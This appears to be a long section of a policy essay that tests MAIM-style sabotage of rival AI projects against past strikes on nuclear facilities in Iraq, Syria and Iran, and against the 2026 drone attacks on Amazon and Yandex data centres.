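Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, goes further and finds that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid. Some of her evidence became available only after the American invasion of 2003. She describes political support for a weapons option as "inconsistent at best," a phrase quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience it would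 need if it ever got a better reactor that nobody inspected.

This conflicts with the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist, which Reiter cites for the claim that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. Hamza is a doubtful witness. Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar, and a former weapons inspector who had written an article with him came to think he exaggerated. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems more reliable, but even on that account Iraq was moving towards a bomb, though more slowly than Israel feared, by practising on one reactor so that it could later run another in secret.

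### From 400 scientists to 7,000

Three months after the raid, Iraq set up a secret weapons programme with its own staff and plenty of money. Saddam released his best nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, detained since 1979 on suspicion of working with the opposition, and told him that Iraq would need a deterrent against Israel. Reiter reports that the nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The raid cannot account for all of that growth, since Iraq was fighting Iran for most of the decade and sped the programme up again after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the timing of the first steps and Saddam's own explanation for them are strong evidence that the raid contributed.

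The new programme, which relied on enriching uranium now that the reactor was gone, was also much harder to see. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disguise their plants and spread them out. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the conclusion of the Duelfer Report, the American inquiry into Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, that the loss of Osirak had "compelled" this more secret approach.

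Tamsett thinks the raid succeeded because of this change of method. Enrichment proved extremely difficult, and Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was slower and harder, but finds that Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons a decade after the raid. Reiter doubts that Iraq was so close. In August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, and the inspector David Albright later estimated that it could have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Reiter thinks Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 with or without the raid, because its scientists still had basic weapon design problems to solve.

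We can't know how the 1980s would have gone without the raid, so this argument will never be completely settled. But the available evidence suggests that Israel replaced a small, closely watched danger with a larger, hidden one. A war over Kuwait finally removed the larger danger, and no one in 1981 could have counted on that war.

In the earlier calculation, a strike could only reduce the danger, which left this possibility out. Suppose the rival has a 30 percent chance of building something that would do 100 units of harm to the other state, an expected loss of 30. A successful strike halves that harm but doubles the chance that the rival builds it. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 50, which is still 30, so the attacker gains nothing even if the strike itself does it no harm.

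Reiter names Iran and North Korea among the other countries that responded to the raid by starting to scatter and conceal their nuclear facilities. An agreement to leave AI sites exposed might likewise not survive the first strike to enforce it, because the country that was hit would want to hide whatever it rebuilt, and so would governments that had only watched.

### Iran and Iraq bomb each other's reactors

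In 1977 Israel approached Iran about jointly attacking Iraq's nuclear programme, but Iran was not interested. Iran changed its mind when Iraq invaded in September 1980. Eight days into the war, Iranian aircraft hit the Osirak site, but the pilots avoided the reactor itself in case it already contained fuel. French technicians later began repairs.

From March 1984, Iraq repeatedly bombed the nuclear power plant that Iran was building at Bushehr, ignoring an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear installations. West German companies had been helping to build the plant, and a 1987 raid killed a West German nuclear official. Fuhrmann describes these attacks as part of a wider campaign against Iranian industry.

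Each country had an exposed reactor within the other's reach, so if exposed sites work as hostages, each should have been careful about attacking the other's. Neither was, most likely because they were already at war. Once both sides are bombing everything they can reach, the attacker expects retaliation anyway, and hitting one more target adds little to it. A data centre that was safe through years of tension could become an ordinary target within days of the start of a war over something else.

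### Al-Kibar and the value of saying nothing

Syria built its reactor at al-Kibar, beside the Euphrates in the eastern desert, with help from North Korea. It did not declare the reactor to the IAEA and relied mainly on secrecy to protect it. After Israel discovered the reactor in 2007, Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined. "The Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat," he wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, but he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. Both governments thought the building would be easy to destroy, but only Israel, which had far more to fear from a Syrian bomb, thought an attack was worth the risk.

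Israeli F-15s and F-16s destroyed the al-Kibar reactor on 6 September 2007, shortly before it could start operating. As at Osirak, bombing the reactor once it was running would have risked contamination, in this case of the Euphrates, on which much of Syria and Iraq depends.

Israel did not admit to the al-Kibar attack until 2018. Syria announced that Israeli aircraft had dropped munitions on empty land, and President Bashar al-Assad later said that they had hit an unused military building. Syria's leaders knew who had bombed them and why, but as long as Israel did not claim the attack, they did not have to explain to their public why they were not retaliating. Demanding revenge would also have meant admitting that they had built an illegal reactor. Syria instead bulldozed the ruins, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more, although inspectors found traces of uranium there in 2008.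 The United States also kept quiet for seven months, and Bush said afterwards that revealing the story earlier could have made retaliation more likely.

An AI developer's government could likewise pretend that nothing had happened after a cyberattack that its experts could trace but the public could not see. That would be much harder after missiles had hit a data centre that thousands of people worked in or relied on. MAIM calls for talks about sabotage in advance, which would also make this pretence harder for both sides. Israel stayed silent about al-Kibar despite the very public Begin doctrine, but it was lucky that Syria wanted silence even more.

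The strike on al-Kibar has a better claim to success than the one on Osirak, since nobody has shown that Syria built another reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's brief for the Belfer Center offers a reason. A country at an early stage may find it too expensive to start again and may struggle to find another supplier. A country that has partly learned to make its own nuclear fuel may or may not rebuild. One that has fully mastered fuel production can rebuild quickly, has influential people who want to, and may decide after an attack that it needs the bomb.

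The leading American and Chinese AI developers are plainly in the last position in terms of knowledge. But a country that could not make enough advanced chips might be closer to Syria's position if its foreign suppliers refused to replace the hardware it had lost.

### Counting the attacks that never happened

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009; final version 2010) was the first large statistical study of when states use force against nuclear programmes. Its dataset runs from 1941 to 2000 and includes every case Fuhrmann and Kreps found in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. An attack counts if a government authorized it and meant it to delay the target's development of nuclear weapons.

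By these rules, the data include American planning against China in the early 1960s, but not the Soviet threats of 1969, because China had already tested a weapon. The al-Kibar strike happened too late to be included. Many of the attacks that states considered but did not carry out are little known. Egypt had plans to destroy Dimona during the crisis of 1967. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African nuclear plant. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute.

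The strongest predictors of whether a state would attack a nuclear programme, or consider attacking it, were a history of violent conflict with the target and a highly authoritarian government there. Both presumably make a future bomb look more dangerous. Fuhrmann gives the example of Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel. But the two countries had never fought a major war with each other, and Israel did not attack Algeria's reactors.

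Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) estimate the effect of past conflict at 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so an estimate this large would be unlikely to appear by chance. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020, but they reran the original code on the original data. This confirmed the arithmetic but did not test the choice of cases.

The finding on regime type is harder to interpret. Every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear sites were bombed was undemocratic, although four democracies, Australia, Britain, France and India, also considered or built the bomb. But Australia, Britain and France were friends of the country best able to attack them, and Pakistan considered bombing India's nuclear sites in 1984. Democracy alone would therefore not reassure the owner of an AI site whose rival already regarded it as an enemy.

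Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks, which suggests that the threat of retaliation might not protect exposed AI sites. Yet Fuhrmann's later survey describes many governments that held back because of the likely consequences. The United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly for that reason, and Indian officials feared that "the international community would condemn us."

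The method of counting may explain the conflict. The dataset counts a government that plans a strike and then abandons it for fear of retaliation as a case, much like one that drops bombs. If the threat of retaliation deters governments mainly at the last moment, an analysis that groups planned and actual strikes together could miss the effect. The result would then mean only that a frightened government will draw up plans against a dangerous opponent, which is believable and much less alarming.

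### Why strikes look safer than they are

In 1994 the United States seriously considered bombing North Korea's nuclear facilities. Defense Secretary William Perry later said that he and his colleagues had been prepared to risk war. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck's warning, "If we pull an Osirak, they will be coming south." North Korea's reactor was as exposed as Iraq's, but its army was within reach of Seoul. The crisis ended in a diplomatic agreement, so a list of how countries responded to strikes on their reactors leaves out North Korea.

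States tend to attack where they expect little retaliation, so the historical record has a selection bias and provides little evidence about what would happen elsewhere. Suppose there are 20 exposed sites. The owners of ten would retaliate against an attack with a probability of 10 percent, and the owners of the other ten with a probability of 80 percent. Attackers can tell the two groups apart and bomb only the first ten sites. A historian who finds ten attacks and, on average, one case of retaliation might conclude that retaliation is rare, even though it would follow an attack on any of the other ten sites with a probability of 80 percent.

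A government that used Osirak and al-Kibar to estimate the chance of retaliation by a great power would attack far too readily. In the earlier model, suppose retaliation brings a loss of 40 and the attack itself a loss of 1. At a 10 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 5, and striking an exposed site is worthwhile once the chance that the rival's project is decisive passes 11 percent. At an 80 percent chance of retaliation, the expected loss is 33 and the threshold is 73 percent.

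Attackers also choose targets they think they can destroy. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each depended on a single facility, so Israel had to hit only one building. He expected an attack on Iran to achieve much less, because Iran had at least half a dozen important sites. Attacks on Iran began in June 2025. Results were worse when attackers could not choose their timing so carefully. In the Gulf War of 1991, many American bombs missed Iraq's nuclear plants, and some plants escaped because the United States did not know about them.

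Because of this bias, the absence of retaliation after Osirak and al-Kibar is poor evidence that a strike on American or Chinese AI would go unanswered. The sites nobody attacked are also part of the evidence, and several of them belonged to countries that could hit back hard from elsewhere. In Fuhrmann's survey, which goes up to about 2012, no state attacked the nuclear facilities of a country that already had nuclear weapons during peacetime.

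## The strikes on Iran from June 2025: escalation after a first strike

Iraq and Syria each had one reactor for Israel to hit, but Iran in 2025 had 22 declared nuclear facilities, some deep underground, and missiles that could reach Israel and American bases in the region. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear programme that June, and the fighting ended after twelve days. They attacked Iran again in February 2026, and that war was still going on in early December. Hendrycks and Khoja cite American action against the programme as an example of the disruption MAIM relies on, so the aftermath is directly relevant to their proposal.

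### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to an immediate visit. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day, and 17 months later the inspectors had still not seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

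Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), relayed Iran's report that Natanz was the only enrichment site hit so far (*Director General Grossi's Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*). Israel later attacked other sites, and Iran fired missiles at Israel. The United States joined in on 22 June with overnight air attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, as the IAEA confirmed in *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025).

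Iran answered the American attack on 23 June by firing 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. It gave notice beforehand, and President Trump publicly thanked it for doing so. The missiles killed nobody. The United States and Qatar mediated a ceasefire between Iran and Israel that took effect the next day. Iran's response to an attack on its most valuable nuclear sites was limited enough that Washington could leave it unanswered.

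### Surface buildings and a mountain

Israel could wreck surface buildings with its own aircraft, but attacking Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain, required American bombers carrying 30,000-pound bombs designed to break through rock. Israel had neither these bombs nor planes that could carry them.

| Site | Protection | June 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz enrichment plants | Partly underground | Israel hit the site on the first day, the US on 22 June | Strikes damaged entrance buildings |
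| Fordow enrichment plant | Inside a mountain | US bombs left craters; damage below unknown | Unexplained activity before the war |
| Isfahan processing plants | Mostly on the surface | Israel hit them several times; US attacks added extensive damage | Status unknown to the IAEA |
| Isfahan storage tunnels | Underground | Strikes apparently hit the entrances | Regular traffic at the entrance before the war |
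| Khondab heavy-water plant | On the surface | Damaged | Severely damaged |

Burying Fordow did part of what hardening is supposed to do, since it put the site beyond the reach of Israel, the state most eager to attack. But it also gave Israel a reason to bring in a stronger ally, the United States. This fits fairly well with what *Against Racing to AGI* warns about hardened AI projects.

The attackers also learned less from the bigger attack. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warns nuclear non-proliferation regime 'is on the line'*, Grossi expected "very significant damage" at Fordow because centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, cannot tolerate much vibration, but he said nobody, including the IAEA, could assess the damage underground.

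### Months or years

Trump announced on the night of the American strikes that they had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment plants. Within days reporters obtained a preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which estimated that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The director of the CIA responded that Iran would need years to rebuild several of the sites. On 2 July a Pentagon spokesman estimated the setback at one to two years. Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could have some centrifuges running again within months.

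The longer estimates have held up better for the known plants. Iranian officials said they had stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In November 2026 Reuters was still describing Iran's enrichment plants as destroyed or badly damaged. Yet in his February 2026 State of the Union address, Trump said Iran had restarted the programme he had called obliterated. Inspectors could not confirm or refute either statement.

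The estimates also measured different things. Rebuilding a large enrichment plant could take years. Making a bomb from uranium that survived the attack, using a small number of centrifuges at a secret site, might take much less time. A strike can therefore set back large-scale enrichment by a long time but a bomb by only a short time, and the delay to a bomb matters more to a government afraid of one.

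### The 440.9 kilograms

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the attacks. Weapons designers usually want about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done at lower levels. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of this stock. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that, by the IAEA's yardstick, the stock would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. The same article, from February 2026, reports that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the stock was intact.

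Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where the stock is. On 13 June 2025, the day of Israel's first strikes, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials, according to *IAEA chief demands access to Iran’s nuclear sites* (2025). Iranian state media later said that the stock had left the three sites before the American bombs fell, according to the Press Trust of India's *Violence, destruction could reach unthinkable levels if diplomacy fails*. Grossi gave a slightly different account in March 2026, saying the agency believed that a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran already stored some of it. Both accounts could be partly true, since Iran may have moved some of the stock into those tunnels.

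Nine days passed between the first Israeli strikes and the first American ones. That gap is relevant to MAIM's escalation ladder. Slow escalation gives a rival time to back down, but a government that expects worse attacks after each step may use that time to hide what it most wants to keep instead of negotiating.

The earlier strike calculation can include this problem. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival has already moved its most dangerous product, in which case the attack averts only a tenth of the loss. A successful attack on an exposed site then averts an average of 30 percent of the loss instead of half, and the threshold rises from 0.47 to 21 ÷ 27, or about 0.78. A government that overlooks this and attacks at 0.6 expects an average gain of 6 but takes an average loss of 4.8.

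The problem would be worse with model weights because they can be copied, whereas enriched uranium is heavy and Iran could make more only by running centrifuges.

### What satellites could not settle

Iran had restricted inspections well before the bombing. In February 2021 it stopped applying an agreement that gave the IAEA wider access, and inspectors could no longer monitor its centrifuge workshops. The attacks ended most of the monitoring that remained. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

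Iran restored some access for inspectors, who returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in late August. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting everything else. Iran terminated it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium. By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility except one still in the early stages of construction, but into none of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

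The agency normally aims to check highly enriched uranium every month (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*), but by then it had not checked Iran's for more than eight months. It bought commercial satellite images, which showed vehicles regularly using the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels. The vehicles could have been moving uranium or clearing rubble.

A picture like that can settle very little. Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a state is secretly building a bomb. They think there is a 90 percent chance that vehicles would appear at the tunnel if it is, and a 60 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing vehicles raises their estimate only to 27 percent. Now suppose inspectors can also count the containers, with a 95 percent chance of finding some missing if the state is building a bomb and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Finding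 a shortage would raise the estimate from 27 percent to about 95 percent, while finding every container would lower it to about 2 percent.

A government willing to attack at a 25 percent probability would attack after seeing the vehicles, although in nearly three cases out of four an inspection would have changed its mind. So a first strike can leave the attacker more afraid than before, even if the target's programme has shrunk, because the attacker can no longer rule out the worst case.

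Iran blames the attacks for inspectors' loss of access. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran told IAEA members in November 2026 there was no "solid guarantee" against inspection data being used for further attacks. Iran pointed out that the United States sits on the agency's board and was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany called this "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

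Iran may well have had both motives. A country that expects more bombing has good reason to conceal what survived, and Iran could also use uncertainty about its stock as leverage in negotiations. In February 2026 Grossi told Iran that it could not make inspections conditional on an end to threats. He was right under the treaty, but inspectors still did not get into the tunnels. Iran had agreed to an inspection on the eve of the first attack, but afterwards it treated inspectors as people who might be gathering information for the next one. This is a serious problem for the idea that MAIM can obtain inspections through threats.

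### The war that began in February 2026

American and Iranian negotiators met indirectly in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi advising. On 27 February the IAEA said the negotiations were ongoing and that it expected technical discussions in Vienna the following week. The same day, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that unexplained work at the bombed plants might complicate the talks. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February.

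The strikes hit hundreds of targets and killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, along with other senior officials. Israel's defence minister called them a "pre-emptive attack", though Iran denied that it had meant to attack the United States. If Iran's denial was true, at least the American part of the war was preventive rather than pre-emptive.

This time Iran's reply was much larger. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and countries across the Gulf, and it blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide fuel crisis. A two-week ceasefire began on 8 April. After talks in Islamabad failed, the United States blockaded Iran's ports. On 17 June the two countries signed a memorandum meant to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iran attacked commercial ships in the strait.

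Talks through Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough at the start of November, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). A week later, Trump called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, CNN reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026). By 1 December he had decided that the United States no longer needed an agreement. Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026) adds that Iranian officials said the same day that they had plans to end the blockade by force, and that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would.

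On 7 December ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring. Three days earlier an American F-16 pilot had ejected over the strait because of what the US military called "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Araghchi said Iran had never left the negotiating table and that "it was the Americans who bombed" it.

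Nuclear sites were a fairly small part of the 2026 campaign. The IAEA saw damage to entrance buildings at Natanz, severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. According to The Jerusalem Post, as of 19 November 2026 the United States and Israel had launched no major strikes on Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025. Israeli officials said in March that they had destroyed a secret underground weapons facility, but outsiders had too little access to the country to check this reliably.

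### Did the quiet ending of 2025 invite the next attack?

The main argument that the June 2025 strikes made further attacks more likely is that they showed Washington and Israel how Iran would probably respond. Before then, an attacker had to worry that bombing Iran's nuclear sites would set off a regional war. After the US bombed them, Iran fired 14 missiles at a largely evacuated American air base in Qatar and accepted a ceasefire. An attacker could reasonably conclude that Iran was weaker or more cautious than feared.

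The previous section's example, in which some states retaliate heavily 80 percent of the time and others 10 percent, illustrates how much one mild response can matter. An attacker that thinks its target is equally likely to be either kind puts the chance of heavy retaliation at 45 percent. After one attack that brings only a mild response, it lowers that estimate to about 23 percent. With the same costs as in that example, the threshold for striking an exposed site falls by about half, from 0.42 to 0.22, so the attacker needs less evidence to strike.

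The first round also left a dispute that a second attack might seem to settle. Most of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium had probably survived, the United States wanted Iran to give it up, and the inspectors who might have eased fears about it could not reach it. The United States had also openly attacked Iran's nuclear sites once without serious consequences for itself, so the second decision to attack was less of a departure from past policy than the first.

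There is a good case that the second round of strikes had causes other than the first. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of anti-government protesters, and the United States began its largest military build-up in the region since 2003. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, lobbied Trump for an attack aimed at Iran's leaders. When the war started, Trump gave its purpose as regime change, citing the killing of protesters and Iran's support for armed groups abroad as well as the nuclear danger. Israel and Iran had also exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024, before anyone bombed Natanz. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that past violent conflict predicts attacks on nuclear programmes, so both rounds may have had the same older cause.

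The choice of targets supports this second case. If the missing uranium had been the main reason for war, the attacks would probably have fallen much more heavily on the places where Iran might be keeping it. The first view could still be right if the tunnels were hard to destroy and removing the government was a way of dealing with uranium nobody could reach. But most of the attacks hit other targets, so they are weak evidence that the nuclear programme played a large role.

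The 2025 exchange probably made the war easier to start without being its main cause. The protests and the build-up better explain the timing, while Iran's mild response in 2025 helps explain why the risk looked acceptable. The records that would show how much weight Trump and Netanyahu gave each factor are not public, and a single case is not enough to separate the effects of causes that occurred together.

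The second round showed that Iran's restraint after the first was an unreliable guide to how it would respond to a larger attack. Iran could hold back in 2025, when its government's survival did not depend on its reply. In 2026 the attackers killed its supreme leader and called on Iranians to overthrow the state, which left the surviving leaders with much less to gain from restraint. An attacker who judges the likely response to a larger strike by the response to a smaller one is likely to underestimate the retaliation.

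A strike that only delays a programme will leave the attacker facing the same choice later, usually with poorer information, and each further strike brings another risk of escalation. If each round had an independent 20 percent chance of growing into a major war, three rounds would have a 49 percent chance of producing at least one. A government that adopts sabotage as a standing policy needs to consider the combined risk of all the strikes, and MAIM's supporters would have to expect repeated strikes if the rival kept rebuilding.

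### What carries over to nuclear powers

Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not do serious damage to the American mainland, so the United States could kill its leader and blockade its ports without risking the loss of a city. China and the United States could not do the same to each other without that risk. The strikes on Iran are therefore weak evidence about whether either would bomb the other's AI sites. If Iran had been able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, that threat might have prevented both rounds of strikes.

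However, nuclear weapons did not protect their owners from all retaliation. Israel is widely believed to have at least 90 warheads, and Iran still fired missiles at it. The United States, by its own estimate, had spent $48.3 billion on the war by November, and the resulting fuel prices helped cause the president's party to lose control of Congress. Iran inflicted much of this harm through the Strait of Hormuz and attacks on neighbouring countries, where drones also hit commercial data centres. Its ability to hurt others did not depend on the nuclear sites it had lost. Schelling's rule recommends this arrangement, with valuable sites exposed and the means of retaliation elsewhere, but it failed to deter an attack. Iran's enemies may have underestimated what it could do, or they may have thought the gains would outweigh the harm.

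The information problems should carry over much better. Having nuclear weapons doesn't help an attacker find material that its rival has moved, or get inspectors readmitted after a strike. These problems could be more dangerous between nuclear powers, because each would be guessing about the other's next attack as well as the state of its AI. The United States could tolerate eight months of not knowing what was in the Isfahan tunnels, but a government could feel that it had only days to act if it thought its rival might have saved a decisive AI model and might soon use it against the government's nuclear forces.

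## Data centres attacked in 2026: the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia

On 1 March 2026, a day after the war with Iran began, drones hit an Amazon data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Within another day Iranian drones had struck a second Amazon site there and damaged one in Bahrain. In October Ukraine hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, after Russia had attacked data centres in Ukraine. No government had agreed to leave any of these sites open to attack, so these attacks do not test MAIM directly, but they are evidence of what happens to a large computing site when an enemy attacks it.

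### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. It divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites meant to take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The UAE region has three. In its public log, AWS (2026) first attributed the disruption to a local power fault in one zone. Nearly five hours later it reported that "objects" had struck the building and started a fire, and that firefighters had cut the power. It advised customers to use the other two zones. About 17 hours after the first report, one of those two zones and a zone in Bahrain also lost power.

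The strikes caused structural damage, and firefighting added water damage. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Amazon's list of disrupted services in the UAE included Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to build and run AI models.

Amazon had designed its storage to survive the complete loss of one zone, and for most of a day it did. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones out of three broke the standard recovery plans. Those plans work well against accidents, which rarely strike two places at once. If each zone has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year, and the accidents are independent, the chance that two particular zones both fail that year is one in 10,000. But an enemy who has hit one zone will probably try for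 another. If the chance of losing the first zone is still 1 percent and the second attempt works half the time, the chance of losing both is one in 200.

Amazon's forecasts became steadily worse.

| Date | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| First reports | Recovery several hours away | Recovery to take many hours |
| 2 March | At least a day | At least a day |
| 30 April | Several months | Several months |
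| 15 September | Data held only in one zone lost; no date for restoring service | All data held only in the region lost; next update in early 2027 |

Part of the decline came from new damage. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported a further disruption in Bahrain on 24 March. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reported that the region lost a second zone in April, which took it completely offline. In the UAE, Amazon described the third zone as working normally in March but counted it among the affected zones by September. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, the company still listed both regions as disrupted.

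Amazon's engineers restored some functions without repairing the buildings. By 3 March they had changed the storage software in the UAE so that customers could save new files and read them back, but files from before the attack still depended on the damaged equipment. Most customers eventually got their systems running again in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach, but some had waited too long. MongoDB, a database company, told customers in a notice titled *Impaired Cluster Operations* that work in Bahrain could no longer be moved elsewhere and that data held only there could not be recovered.

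In September AWS concluded that this data was permanently lost, along with anything customers had stored only in the first UAE zone. An AI project can protect its model weights by keeping copies elsewhere. Amazon's customers could have done the same, and those in Bahrain had weeks of warning, but some still left data in one place. An AI developer would presumably take more care with its most valuable file, but it might keep fewer copies than it would like because each one is another that could be stolen.

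Amazon owned the buildings and still took six and a half months to work out what it had lost, partly because the continuing war slowed the work. A foreign government relying on satellite pictures would have much more trouble telling whether an attack had set a rival's AI project back by a week or a year. If it feared the delay was short, it might attack again.

### Why Iran hit them

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the AWS site in Bahrain because it did computing work for the US armed forces, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations.

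The Guards' explanation may have been an excuse, but Amazon could not easily have disproved it. A cloud site runs programs for thousands of customers on the same kinds of machine, and outsiders cannot see which programs belong to an army. A state that kept military work out of its data centres might therefore still fail to convince an enemy that it had done so.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes Iran's attacks on the Gulf monarchies as pressure on the United States to accept a ceasefire. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran wanted to make investors doubt whether the Gulf was safe for AI projects. The second aim could have served the first, because frightened investors and Gulf rulers might have lobbied Washington to stop the war.

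Iran hit computing sites because they were valuable to its enemy's friends and within range, not to delay a model or stop a rival from reaching some level of ability. It also had little to fear from retaliation against its own computing sites. In the earlier example of a small AI sector attacking a large one, the attacker still had 27 points to lose, and Iran probably had less than that.

Iran also attacked countries other than its main enemy. It could reach American-owned computers in the Gulf much more easily than anything in the United States. If an American company trained an important model in the Gulf, a rival great power might also be tempted to attack it there, because it could do so without sending missiles towards the United States that American commanders might mistake for a nuclear attack. The rival would still be attacking American property and probably killing people, but it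 might expect a milder response than if it attacked the United States itself.

### Ukraine's reprisal against Yandex

Overnight on 8 October, Ukrainian drones started a fire at a Yandex data centre in the Russian town of Sasovo. The site, which held two of the company's supercomputers, shut down completely, but nobody was hurt, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Yandex, like Amazon, first announced a power outage without mentioning drones. Its customers noticed the disruption anyway, because its network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*.

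Ukraine damaged three of Yandex's five data centres in four days. After the first was hit, in Sasovo, Yandex moved its work to the other four, which it said were running normally. By the morning of 9 October drones had disabled several modules of one of these, in Kaluga. Yandex said it was very difficult to give a timeline for repairs, and its shares fell by about 4 percent, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). On 11 October a strike stopped all work at another, in Vladimir, and disrupted dozens of cloud services (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026)).

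After Ukraine's strikes on three Russian data centres, Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts that the strikes will also set back Russian AI. Two of the three sites did AI work alongside ordinary cloud services, and Yandex's supercomputers used American-designed Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. The effect on the global AI race should be minimal because Russia is already behind the United States and China, by as much as three to five years according to a Kremlin-aligned university.

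Like Syria after al-Kibar, Russia would depend on foreign suppliers to rebuild. Its engineers know how to build another supercomputer, but the chip suppliers' governments do not want them to have the chips. The same drones would do less lasting harm to a company that could order new chips the next day. How long a strike delays an AI project may therefore depend as much on export controls as on the damage from the attack.

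Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets in Ukraine. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, also places them in a wider campaign against the infrastructure of large Russian businesses, and says the campaign had not previously included data centres. Ukraine probably wanted both to retaliate and to damage Russia's economy. Economically important targets suit a reprisal, and a government attacking its enemy's economy has good reason to call the attacks retaliation.

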